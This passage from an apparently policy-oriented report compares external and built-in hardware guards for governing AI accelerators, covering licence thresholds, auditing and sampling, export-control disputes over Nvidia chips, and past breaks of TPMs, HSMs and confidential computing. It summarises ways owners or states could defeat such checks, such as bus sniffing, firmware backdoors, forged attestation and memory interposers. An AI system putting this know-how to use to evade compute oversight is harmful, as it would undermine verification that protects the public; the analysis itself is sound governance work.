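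Coercion wouldn't require an attack. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes governing AI agents through licensed hardware, places governing authority in the licence-signing key, because a device stops when its licence expires. It calls for local licence checks so that devices can keep working without a connection to the authority. This protects against a network failure, but it wouldn't help an owner whose licence the authority refused to renew.

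Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one government to impose new rules but can make it easier to shut chips down. If *k* of *n* governments must sign each licence, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop every chip by refusing to sign. With five governments and four required signatures, two refusals are enough. If only two signatures were required, four governments would have to refuse, but any two could approve new restrictions.

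The signatories could use different thresholds for different decisions, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for updates. Two governments might be enough to renew a licence under the existing rules, while four would have to approve stricter rules. But it is difficult to decide what counts as stricter. A security fix might also block previously allowed work, and if it therefore needed four signatures, two governments could keep renewing licences for firmware with a known flaw.

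Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one government from ordering a shutdown, but chips could still shut down when a licence expires, because that requires no order.

A minimal set of rules that the owner can always return to would limit the damage from coercion. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that would slow the accelerator without stopping it. Allowing too much speed would weaken any later agreement, and allowing too little would hardly protect the owner. They see a larger problem in making the fallback permanent. Nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owner's cooperation, so an owner who wanted to break the rules could switch to it and exploit the flaw.

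## Who can audit each design, and what if the chip maker is not trusted?

The sceptic also grants that outsiders could audit an external guard separately from the accelerator. A small guard with a public design is easier to examine than a chip with 80 billion transistors and many trade secrets. The value of a separate audit depends on which parts enforce the rules. In arrangement A, auditing the guard and the enclosure covers nearly everything the verifier relies on. In arrangement B, the accelerator's link circuits, firmware and root of trust enforce the encrypted-only rule, and auditing the guard examines none of them.

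The verifier worries that the owner will cheat, but the owner also needs an audit because it worries that the guard will spy on its models or shut down its chips. Baker and colleagues warn that even a simple network tap or sensor could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

### What an auditor has to establish

An auditor must check whether the published design is sound, whether the manufactured part matches it, and whether the part is running the approved firmware. All three checks are necessary because a factory could add a few transistors to a sound design, and an owner could load altered firmware onto a genuine part.

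Publishing the design lets anyone look for mistakes, and formal verification can catch some of them, but a deliberately planted weakness may still escape notice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the guard together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to explain away a choice that only makes sense as a backdoor. They think joint design matters most for the secure enclosure, because formal verification is much less useful for physical defences than for logic.

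According to Baker and colleagues, auditors would check the manufactured chip in two steps. They would first check that its physical layout is the one the designer declared, and then that this layout implements the declared circuit with nothing added. For the first step they would use delayering, stripping away the chip one layer at a time and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. Delayering destroys the chip, so auditors can only do it to a sample.

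For the second step, auditors could reconstruct the circuit from the scans. They could also rerun the software that turned the circuit description into a layout, but this can take up 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

Checking the firmware relies on attestation, which compares the chip's signed report with an approved value. If the chip's maker supplies that value, a match shows only that the chip is running what its maker intended. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could work out the value together by simulating a correct start-up.

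A more basic problem is that the first code to run on a chip reports its own hash, so malicious start-up code could report the hash of the approved version instead. To rule this out, auditors may have to strip some chips layer by layer and read the start-up code from the chip's memory. An owner could also swap the firmware between checks. One remedy is a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware and can never go down.

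### Auditing a small external guard

Aarne and Petrie describe how rival states could oversee the production of guards. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factory and, where possible, would lock its machines to the agreed design. Each guard would go to a randomly chosen testing site not run by the manufacturer. Customers would receive a random assortment of guards, so a state that had corrupted one batch couldn't count on buying it.

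Testers would then examine about one in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly. They would try to provoke unexpected behaviour, check that the self-disablement circuit works, and image the chip in detail. If they sample a share *p* of all devices and *n* devices are compromised, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 |
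|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

(Aarne and Petrie also give 63% for 1,000 devices, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none of them, which is 37%.)

These figures assume that testers recognise every compromised device they pick. Aarne and Petrie would allow testers to limit the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, to some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one sampled device in ten, and only imaging could reveal the change, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%.

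Sampling works best against an attacker who needs many devices, such as a state planning a large secret training run. It offers almost no protection against someone smuggling a finished model out of a protected cluster, because that may take only one device.

The guard can also be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne point out that its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and that anyone can audit the configuration. Users can also load different configurations that do the same job. A saboteur in the factory then can't predict which part of the chip will hold the keys, so it's hard to know where to put a backdoor. But the auditor also has to check the configuration on every running device.

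The three voting guards described earlier as protection against failure also make the audit easier. The auditor only needs to prove that no two guards have backdoors that work together, not that every guard is clean. But if all three follow the same published design, they share any flaw in it.

Aarne and Petrie propose a version for two rival blocs. All data passes through two guards, one made by each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs weren't colluding. If the security hardware added 5% to the cost of a chip, they expect this duplication might raise the added cost to 10%. But either bloc could stop the other's accelerators by deliberately building a guard that gives a different output. Adding a third guard and using the majority output would prevent this, but the blocs would have to find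 a maker that neither controls.

The part that compares the two outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs inside one another.

An owner can limit the harm from a guard it doesn't fully trust by controlling the guard's communications. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting its outgoing messages to an agreed amount and type of data, and keeping it off the internet. These limits make it harder for the guard to leak information, and harder for anyone to send a shutdown command to many guards at once.

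### Auditing a block inside the accelerator

An open-source guard block on the accelerator die could build on OpenTitan or on Caliptra, another open-source project that Aarne and Petrie consider promising. Auditors could read the published design, locate the block on the die and scan only that region, which is much less work than checking the whole chip.

Scanning is still expensive because every scan destroys an accelerator. Sampling one in 1,000 of 4 million external guards at $1,500 each would destroy $6 million of hardware. Sampling 4 million H100s at the same rate, at $30,000 each, would destroy $120 million. The cost to the maker would be lower, since the price includes its profit. Auditors could also take some dies before packaging, but they would then miss any later changes to the chip.

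Delayering is also slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning them in parallel. For 100 layers that would take at least 100 chips, or $3 million worth of H100s. This works well if every copy has the backdoor, but it would usually miss a backdoor in only a few chips, because it scans just one layer of each.

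Even if the block is trustworthy, the proprietary circuitry around it may not be. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier would have to confirm that an open-source root of trust is really working as part of the chip and isn't a decoy. For example, the block might check the firmware of one processor while a second processor can start from another memory without the block's involvement. The block would then correctly attest that all the firmware it checked was approved, even if the second processor was running unapproved firmware. Or the block might rely on a wire that indicates whether the links are encrypted, and the surrounding circuits might hold that wire permanently at "yes". The block would then sign a false statement whenever the links were unencrypted, even though the block itself was working correctly.

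For arrangement B, an auditor would have to trace every path by which data could reach a port unencrypted. Those paths run through the link circuits, the memory controllers and processors with access to the whole chip, which are the parts the maker is least willing to publish. Baker and colleagues suggest that makers could disclose the relevant parts confidentially. They add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, so disclosing it on purpose may harm makers less than it seems.

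Testing from the outside can't rule out a backdoor either. An auditor could connect an accelerator to a test device, send it unencrypted data and confirm that it rejects the data. But a hidden circuit could make the links accept unencrypted data after receiving a secret 128-bit sequence. At a billion guesses a second, trying every sequence would take about 10²² years.

Caliptra's adoption has so far shown very little about this problem. Putting it in a shipping accelerator would give outsiders a public design for one security-critical part of the chip, which is better than a secret one. But nobody appears to have published a comparison between a Caliptra block in a shipping accelerator and the open-source design, or an audit of how the rest of such a chip uses the block. Outside testing of finished chips is also uncommon. Academic hardware-security researchers told Baker and colleagues that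 companies rarely ask leading security labs to attack their products.

### A regulator that can inspect and sue

Separate auditing matters least within one country, where a regulator can visit the data centre, demand records and take the owner to court. Ansari puts commercial companies in the lowest of three tiers of potential attackers and expects them mostly to exploit weak secure boot, flaws in licence checks or loopholes in how they arrange their workloads. They have less reason than a state to cut into chips.

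For this case, a built-in guard (arrangement C) running on existing hardware is probably enough. Petrie and Aarne think even software in a trusted execution environment may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such systems. In EQTY's design, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loads, and a session key then signs any code or data it loads for training. An auditor who receives the detailed logs can check them against the signatures.

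Arrangement B would give the regulator a firmer cap on cluster size, but a developer could still split its work into small jobs. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer could hide the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If the jobs ran at different cloud companies, the regulator would learn more by having the companies share their records than by adding guards. Arrangement A's enclosures would be hard to justify where the regulator can already inspect the owners.

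This assumes that the regulator has some power over the chip maker. A country that imports its accelerators can inspect its own data centres, but it can't order a foreign maker to disclose a design or sign new firmware. It can only threaten to keep the maker's chips out of its market.

### An exporting state that distrusts the buyer

An exporting state often trusts its own chip maker more than it trusts the buyer. In that case, arrangement B's dependence on the maker is not much of a problem, since the company that signs the accelerator's firmware is on the verifier's side. But arrangement C is then simpler, because the maker can add a licence check to its firmware and confidentially show the state how the check works.

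The harder problem is that the buyer has the chip for years, perhaps where no inspector can visit. A tamper-evident seal is of little use if nobody can inspect it. Arrangement A would need an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, and B and C would depend on secure boot withstanding physical attacks. Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid secure boot, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against an attacker who looks for weaknesses by measuring the circuit's power use. The exporter would benefit from combining the off-switches with an enclosure.

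The Chip Security Act, a much more modest measure before the US Congress, would make companies track where their exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement this. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

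Ansari describes how such a signal could work. A server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

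A chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips reached blacklisted Chinese university*, carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s through a Chinese supplier despite being on a US export blacklist. The university also rented access to servers containing H200s and other Nvidia chips. A location check wouldn't reveal the rentals if the servers stayed where the seller expected them to be. The bill also gives the government no way to disable a diverted chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced processor verify a licence before it connects, which is closer to arrangement C.

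In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering it on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

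The exporting government's trust in its own chip maker also has limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating for alleged chip smuggling. The board soon reinstated him. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the board still owed Congress answers about the company's compliance with export controls (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). A government with such doubts might want an independent audit of the firmware even when the maker is a domestic company.

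### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The buyer, by contrast, may worry that the chip maker has built in hidden controls that an exporting state might want. In 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of putting such controls in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" and provide supporting documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

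Ticong (2025) reported in *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* that Nvidia denied its hardware had any backdoors. An account with reported ties to China's state broadcaster went further than the regulator, alleging that hardware backdoors could let someone shut down the H20 remotely and advising Chinese consumers to avoid the chip, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

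As reported, neither accusation identified a particular circuit or piece of firmware. The main evidence in the regulator's statement was that Americans had proposed such features and said they were possible. Proposals for governing chips can therefore make people distrust chips that lack the proposed features.

If the H20 had no backdoor, Nvidia had no quick way to prove it. Any documents would come from the company under suspicion, and no practical test can rule out a secret trigger. Even a complete scan would only show the chip as it left the factory, and Nvidia could later sign firmware that added a shutdown function. A clean audit of an external guard wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the accusation was about the accelerator.

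Arrangement A might have partly protected the buyer. If a jointly vetted guard controlled everything that entered the accelerator, it could block a shutdown order sent over the network. It couldn't stop a timer inside the chip, and it might not detect a trigger hidden in ordinary data.

The dispute doesn't seem to have ended with a public finding. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is 'powering Chinese military'* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese customs officials then blocked shipments. By late 2026, Nvidia was selling only small numbers of H200s there and Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). It isn't clear how much of China's reluctance comes from fear of backdoors. China also wants to rely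 on its own chips, and if that is the main reason, no audit of Nvidia's chips would change its policy.

Infobae reports that in December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and that Nvidia confirmed it could show which country the chips were in. The tool will make future suspicions harder to dismiss, although it is not a backdoor and doesn't support the claims about the H20.

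### Rival states and the dilemma for arrangement B

In an agreement between rival states, the verifier may have to assume that the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user are all colluding to deceive it at their government's request, a scenario Baker and colleagues consider. American inspectors could face Chinese clusters built from Huawei's accelerators, and Chinese inspectors could face American clusters built from Nvidia's.

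A verifier most wants an external guard when it can't trust the other side's chip maker to build the guard. But in arrangement B, that maker builds the circuits that reject unencrypted data and signs the firmware that checks the session keys. A verifier that can't trust the maker to write the policy has little reason to trust it to enforce the encrypted-only rule.

Suppose a maker secretly gave its government a command that opened the links. The government could assemble a secret cluster from ordinary accelerators without tampering with any of them. Inspectors would find every seal intact, and the guards in the declared data centres would work normally. Unlike a physical attack, the command would work on every chip of that model.

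The verifier could ask for the designs of the link circuits, have both sides control the firmware keys, and delayer a sample of chips. If all of this succeeded, arrangement B would be credible. But the verifier would then have audited much of the accelerator, an audit that the separate guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

Arrangement B still makes sense if a verifier trusts the maker's honesty but not its ability to write complicated policy firmware without mistakes, or if both sides buy accelerators from a third country that neither suspects. When rivals make their own chips, arrangement C has the same weakness as B, because the guard is part of the distrusted product.

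Arrangement A avoids most of the dilemma because the two sides need to audit only the guard and the enclosure. The Institute for Progress gives this as the reason for the interlock, which allows verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack."

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make them hard to open. They wouldn't have each bloc design the other's guards, because a hidden flaw in a guard's licensing could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

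Arrangement A also has gaps. Even the best enclosures may not stop a state, and an accelerator from a hostile maker might send data through a channel other than its cables. Baker and colleagues suggest physical barriers, cameras and sensors to limit such channels. The maker could also secretly produce extra accelerators and never enclose them. Inspectors would therefore have to watch chip factories and keep a register of accelerators, whichever arrangement the states chose.

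Sensors would let the verifier avoid relying on the accelerator at all. Baker and colleagues describe external meters that record power use, combined with checks on what the owner says the chips were doing. The verifier reruns random portions of the declared work on separate trusted computers that it supplies and secures, while the owner controls the building and limits what information leaves it. If the declared work needs much less power than the meters recorded, the owner has to explain the difference. The methods for detecting faked records are still unproven, and estimates of computation from power use are imprecise.

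Link encryption interferes with network taps. Baker and colleagues suggest either giving the keys to chips under the owner's supervision or leaving confidential computing off except for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware. For rivals relying on taps and inspectors, unencrypted links in a well-monitored building could be more useful than links encrypted by an accelerator they distrust. Arrangement A avoids this conflict because the guard holds the keys.

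### Tamper evidence and sampling

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. It doesn't have to be tamper-proof, even against states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A laboratory could cut into individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical.

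A rough calculation supports this for large training runs. Suppose a state tampers with 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for old chips, these would need about 25 weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors examine one in 1,000 registered accelerators each year, chosen at random and spread evenly over the year, they will examine about five of the 10,000 in that time. The chance that they examine at least one is over 99%. If they notice the tampering in only one of every ten tampered chips they examine, the chance of catching it falls to about 38%.

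Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to help the inspectors. Guarded devices could log when they were off, and owners would have to explain the gaps, since an attacker would probably need to switch a device off to open it. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks without revealing what the chips were computing. They also note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but that doing so on many accelerators in one data centre would be hard to hide.

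This approach suits arrangement A better than B. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from a state than tampering with finished chips, and such a backdoor wouldn't leave a broken seal. In arrangement A, the rival states can look for backdoors by overseeing the guard's production, but in B they would also have to oversee the production of every type of accelerator.

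Tamper evidence also comes too late for some purposes. It can deter a state from a long training run, but a state that needs only one compromised device to steal a model might accept the risk of discovery. Tamper evidence works only if the states agree beforehand on what happens when an inspector finds an opened enclosure.

It does raise fewer objections about sovereignty, since the IAEA can't switch off a country's reactors. Baker and colleagues describe a similar compromise for chip licences. A small, known set of the owner's chips would approve each licence, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The verifier would learn about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

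## What does the record of built-in and separate security chips show?

Computer makers have chosen between built-in and separate security hardware for more than twenty years. Researchers have broken examples of both, along with sealed security cards and small security cores that share the main processor's die. The failures differ in kind and cost, and each arrangement is more exposed to some than to others.

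### One module, built two ways

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores a computer's secret keys. Windows can keep the key to an encrypted disk in the TPM, which releases it only if the computer has started up with the expected software. Some computers have a separate TPM chip on the motherboard, while others run the TPM as firmware on a security processor inside the CPU. Both versions do the same job, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of external against built-in security hardware.

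The separate chip's weak point is its connection to the CPU. The TPM has to send the disk key across the motherboard, and by default Windows doesn't encrypt the key on the way. In 2019, Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security captured a key from this connection without attacking the TPM itself. In a 2024 video, *Breaking Bitlocker*, a researcher known as stacksmashing did the same on an older laptop in 43 seconds, using a device that cost less than $10.

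Arrangement B has a similar connection, because the external guard has to pass session keys to the accelerator. An owner who read the keys on that connection could give them to an unapproved chip. But this failure is avoidable. The TPM specification already lets the two ends encrypt their messages, and Windows didn't use the option. Arrangement A relies on its enclosure instead.

Intel (2026) says in its yearly platform security report that its built-in TPM works "without the possibility of attacks" on that connection. This is true, but a built-in TPM depends on the processor around it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) broke the security processor inside AMD's CPUs and extracted everything stored by the TPM running on it, using about $200 of equipment and two to three hours with the machine. Tapping a separate TPM's wiring exposes only the keys that pass along it. Arrangement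 C and the accelerator in arrangement B could fail the way AMD's TPM did.

Some mistakes affect both built-in and separate security chips. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke Intel's built-in TPM with a laptop. The study behind this, *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020), also broke a separate STMicroelectronics chip that had passed a demanding security certification. Both leaked private signing keys through the time they took to sign. The researchers recovered a key from Intel's TPM in under two minutes. The attack on the separate chip needed about 30 times as many measurements, which still takes little effort, and the researchers recovered one key over a network.

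Separate chips from Infineon, including TPMs, had a worse fault. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that every chip with the faulty code generated keys with the same weakness, and estimated that recovering a key of a common type would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. Infineon issued new firmware, but owners also had to replace the weak keys.

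Physically opening a separate security chip has been much harder. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former smart-card hacker, showed that he could read the secrets inside an Infineon chip of the kind used in TPMs, but the work took him about six months.

Petrie and Aarne want a guard to be at least resistant to attacks that require cutting into hardware, and fully secure against those that don't, because those spread easily. By that standard, the timing leak and the weak keys are more serious failures than the one the $10 device exploited.

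### Why Microsoft moved its security processor into the CPU

In November 2020, Microsoft announced Pluton, a security processor that sits inside the CPU and can take over the TPM's job, with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as partners. David Weston, who led Windows security, explained in *Meet the Microsoft Pluton processor* (2020) that TPMs had worked well enough that attackers had turned to the channel between the TPM and the CPU, especially when they could steal a PC or get to it briefly. Putting the security processor on the CPU die removes that channel. Weston added that Pluton keeps its most sensitive keys in hardware that even its own firmware can't read.

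His other reason was that PC owners received security firmware from many companies, which made it hard to keep current. Microsoft writes Pluton's firmware itself and can deliver it through Windows Update. Microsoft expected better updates from a built-in processor, which counts against the sceptic's concession that an external guard is at least easier to update. But the advantage came from having one company responsible for the firmware, and an external guard could have that too.

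Pluton is the strongest commercial precedent for arrangement C, but Weston was mainly worried about thieves, so the PC's owner wants Pluton to work. Owners could also do without it. Lenovo shipped its first ThinkPads containing Pluton with it turned off, and Dell said it didn't fit the company's approach to security. A guard that the chip's owner can switch off would be useless for governing AI chips, and it would be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a guard controlled by one American company.

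### Sealed security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that only holds and uses keys. Banks use HSMs to protect PINs and payments. The US government's FIPS 140 standard grades them from Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 4, the device must detect any attempt to penetrate its casing, from any direction, and immediately wipe its secrets. In 1998, IBM's 4758, a plug-in card, became the first device to earn Level 4, and later IBM cards have earned it under newer versions of the standard.

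In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted a bank-grade key from a 4758 without tampering with its casing. The weakness was in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted, and a bank employee with the right permission could have exploited it. Bond and Clayton estimated that the attack required 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM corrected the software early the following year.

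The 4758 is the closest precedent for the enclosed guard in arrangement A. Its rules failed even though its casing held. No one seems to have publicly reported getting through the casing of a Level 4 IBM card, although a government that had done so would be unlikely to announce it. The 4758 is also relevant to the built-in policy engine in arrangement C, because its rules failed while its root of trust held. In the failure model, the choice between a built-in and an external guard depends on how often that happens.

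Other HSMs have held up less well. Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, reported in *Everybody Be Cool, This Is a Robbery!* (2019) that they had taken over a widely used model without physical access. They could read out all its keys and install altered firmware that survived later updates. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every HSM they had got hold of.

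Several of the experts interviewed for the same study still recommended putting such a region in AI chips, because a block with one job is simpler to secure. Nvidia's GPUs have no such region, and Baker and colleagues say the closest equivalent, the GPU System Processor, has a broader job.

### Counting flaws in confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest comparison to a built-in guard, because firmware on the chip enforces rules that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to break. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

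Other figures from that year give a rough breakdown. SecurityWeek reported seven flaws in Intel's root-of-trust firmware. Intel said AMD had 4.4 times as many, or about 31, and 1.8 times as many confidential computing flaws as Intel. That leaves about 17 confidential computing flaws, roughly six for Intel and 11 for AMD.

The later count covers 2023 to 2025 and separates the flaws that each company found itself from those that outsiders found.

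| Firmware | Intel, found internally | Intel, found by outsiders | AMD, found internally | AMD, found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 26 | 5 | 36 | 19 |
| Root of trust | 12 | 0 | 72 | 13 |

The total is 183 flaws in three years, if none appears in both rows. (AMD's confidential computing flaws add up to 55, which is a coincidence.)

Intel compiled these figures and uses them to sell processors. A company that looks harder for flaws, or publishes more of what it finds, will have a higher count, and 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published the flaws it found internally. The counts of flaws found by outsiders are a better comparison, and they also favour Intel, though outsiders may not have spent equal time on both companies' products.

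Intel attributes part of the gap to design. Its security engines mainly check firmware at start-up, whereas AMD's security processor has many other duties, including generating random numbers. If a built-in guard uses the same processor to check the firmware and apply the policy, each new duty adds code that could undermine the root of trust.

Intel fixed 21 hardware flaws in 2024 and found all of them itself. Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, treats this as a sign that Intel's testing works, while Baker and colleagues take it as a sign that outsiders rarely get to test such products thoroughly. Intel can partly answer that concern, since Google's security researchers spent nine months examining Intel's newest confidential computing technology before release, and Microsoft's team examined 29 lines of attack in 2024. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia said it had no bug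 bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

### Flaws that help a machine's operator

Bryant is an Intel employee who chose five AMD flaws to describe, but independent researchers found them. Three would be especially worrying in a chip meant to restrain its owner:

- **RMPocalypse** was a fault in AMD's security processor. For a short time during start-up, the software that manages a server's virtual machines could corrupt the table that protects their memory.
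- **EntrySign** let an attacker forge updates to the CPU's lowest-level code on five generations of AMD processors. AMD had relied on a weak signature check.
- **StackWarp**, which researchers disclosed in January 2026, let a server's operator take control of a confidential virtual machine.

The official severity scores for these flaws are medium, medium and low. Scores are lower when an attack requires administrator control of the machine, because most victims would already be compromised by that point. An accelerator's owner has that control from the start, so a verifier would have to treat a flaw like EntrySign as critical, since an equivalent flaw in arrangement B could let the owner load firmware that lacks the encrypted-only rule.

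AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zeros in place of random numbers while reporting success. If an accelerator or guard generated session keys from such output, the owner might be able to guess them, even though every signature and certificate was genuine. Another flaw, SinkClose, gave attackers access to a highly privileged part of the CPU's firmware. Researchers disclosed it in 2024, but it had been in AMD chips since 2006. A mistake in the encrypted-only rule could go unnoticed for as long.

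### The physical attacks of 2025

Nvidia does not promise that its confidential computing will stop sophisticated physical attacks. *HyperTEE* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more secure processor, similarly excludes attacks that replay old memory contents, on the grounds that these need "expensive equipment and professional expertise".

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 undermined that assumption. Each used a small device placed between a server's CPU and its memory modules. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used a device built for about $50 to defeat memory protection on both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, the older type of server memory. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) reported recovering Intel's attestation key from a DDR4 server with less than $1,000 of equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended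 this to DDR5, the current type, and to the newest confidential computing from Intel and AMD, again for less than $1,000.

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing one customer's data. Bai and colleagues point out that someone with the key can run altered programs that still pass the check. The key holder could also make a sound machine appear untrustworthy, which an owner might do to discredit a verification scheme.

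Chuang and colleagues also used their stolen keys against Nvidia's attestation. They could forge the CPU's part of the reports that a customer checks before a confidential job, without breaking the GPU. The customer would then believe that an unprotected job was running in a protected environment. An auditor who relied on similar evidence, such as EQTY Lab's training records, could be deceived too.

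Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That limit may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, but not for a verifier who distrusts the data centre's owner.

The result is less alarming for the accelerator itself. CPU memory sits in sockets on the motherboard, where an attacker can insert a device between the memory and the processor. High-bandwidth memory is inside the accelerator's package, so an attacker would have to work on the package. The result applies more directly to arrangement B, which has wiring between the guard and the accelerator, and to any scheme in which the server's CPU attests to the accelerator.

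### A security core on the same die

Several companies have put a small security processor on the main chip, as in Apple's Secure Enclave and Microsoft's Pluton. *HECTOR-V*, by Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues, compares this design with the alternatives. A protected mode on the main processor is fast and needs no extra chip, but it shares caches with untrusted programs, and secrets have repeatedly leaked through them. A separate chip avoids the sharing, but its connection is slow and exposed. A security core on the same die has its own caches and a fast connection that an attacker can't easily reach.

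Apple's experience shows that an isolated security processor can protect data when the main processor is compromised. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploited a permanent flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Anyone holding the phone could run it with a cable and free software, and Apple couldn't patch the phones already sold. But the Secure Enclave had its own start-up code and memory, so checkm8 alone didn't expose data locked behind the owner's passcode. In 2020 a Chinese group, Team Pangu, announced a permanent flaw in the Secure Enclave of some older iPhones as well.

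Using a separate security chip didn't protect Apple's Macs from the checkm8 flaw. Their T2 chip, which Nasahl and colleagues list as an external design, was based on an iPhone processor with the same flaw. A guard on a separate chip won't fail independently of the accelerator if both reuse the same start-up code.

AMD's security processor is also a core on the main die, but it has the much poorer history described above. Its position kept the TPM's messages off the motherboard, but Jacob and colleagues still read the TPM's contents. Bai and colleagues add that in AMD's confidential computing, the core handles encryption and attestation, while untrusted software on the main processor does most of the other management.

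Their own design moves those tasks to the dedicated core, which can read the main processor's memory, while the main processor can't read the core's. In a prototype on a programmable chip, the extra hardware used less than 1% of the chip's area and slowed programs by about 2%. A guard on an accelerator die would need the same one-way access, although accelerators run very different work from the test programs.

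Nasahl and colleagues also tested a way to control which cores may use each device on the chip. Every core has an identity wired into its connection, which software can't change, and a small circuit in front of each device rejects requests from the wrong core. An accelerator designer could use this to let only the guard core load session keys into the link-encryption circuits, which would enforce one of arrangement B's hardest requirements in hardware. However, the prototype was a simple processor, and the researchers were mainly concerned with software attacks, not with an owner who has a laboratory.

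### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon uses something close to an external guard commercially at very large scale. Since 2017 its cloud servers have used Nitro cards, separate processors that connect each server to the network and storage. According to Amazon's *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (2022), a customer's programs run on the server's main CPU, but their traffic has to go through the cards, which hold the encryption keys and encrypt the data at full speed. Another chip on the motherboard checks the server's firmware and prevents the main CPU from changing it.

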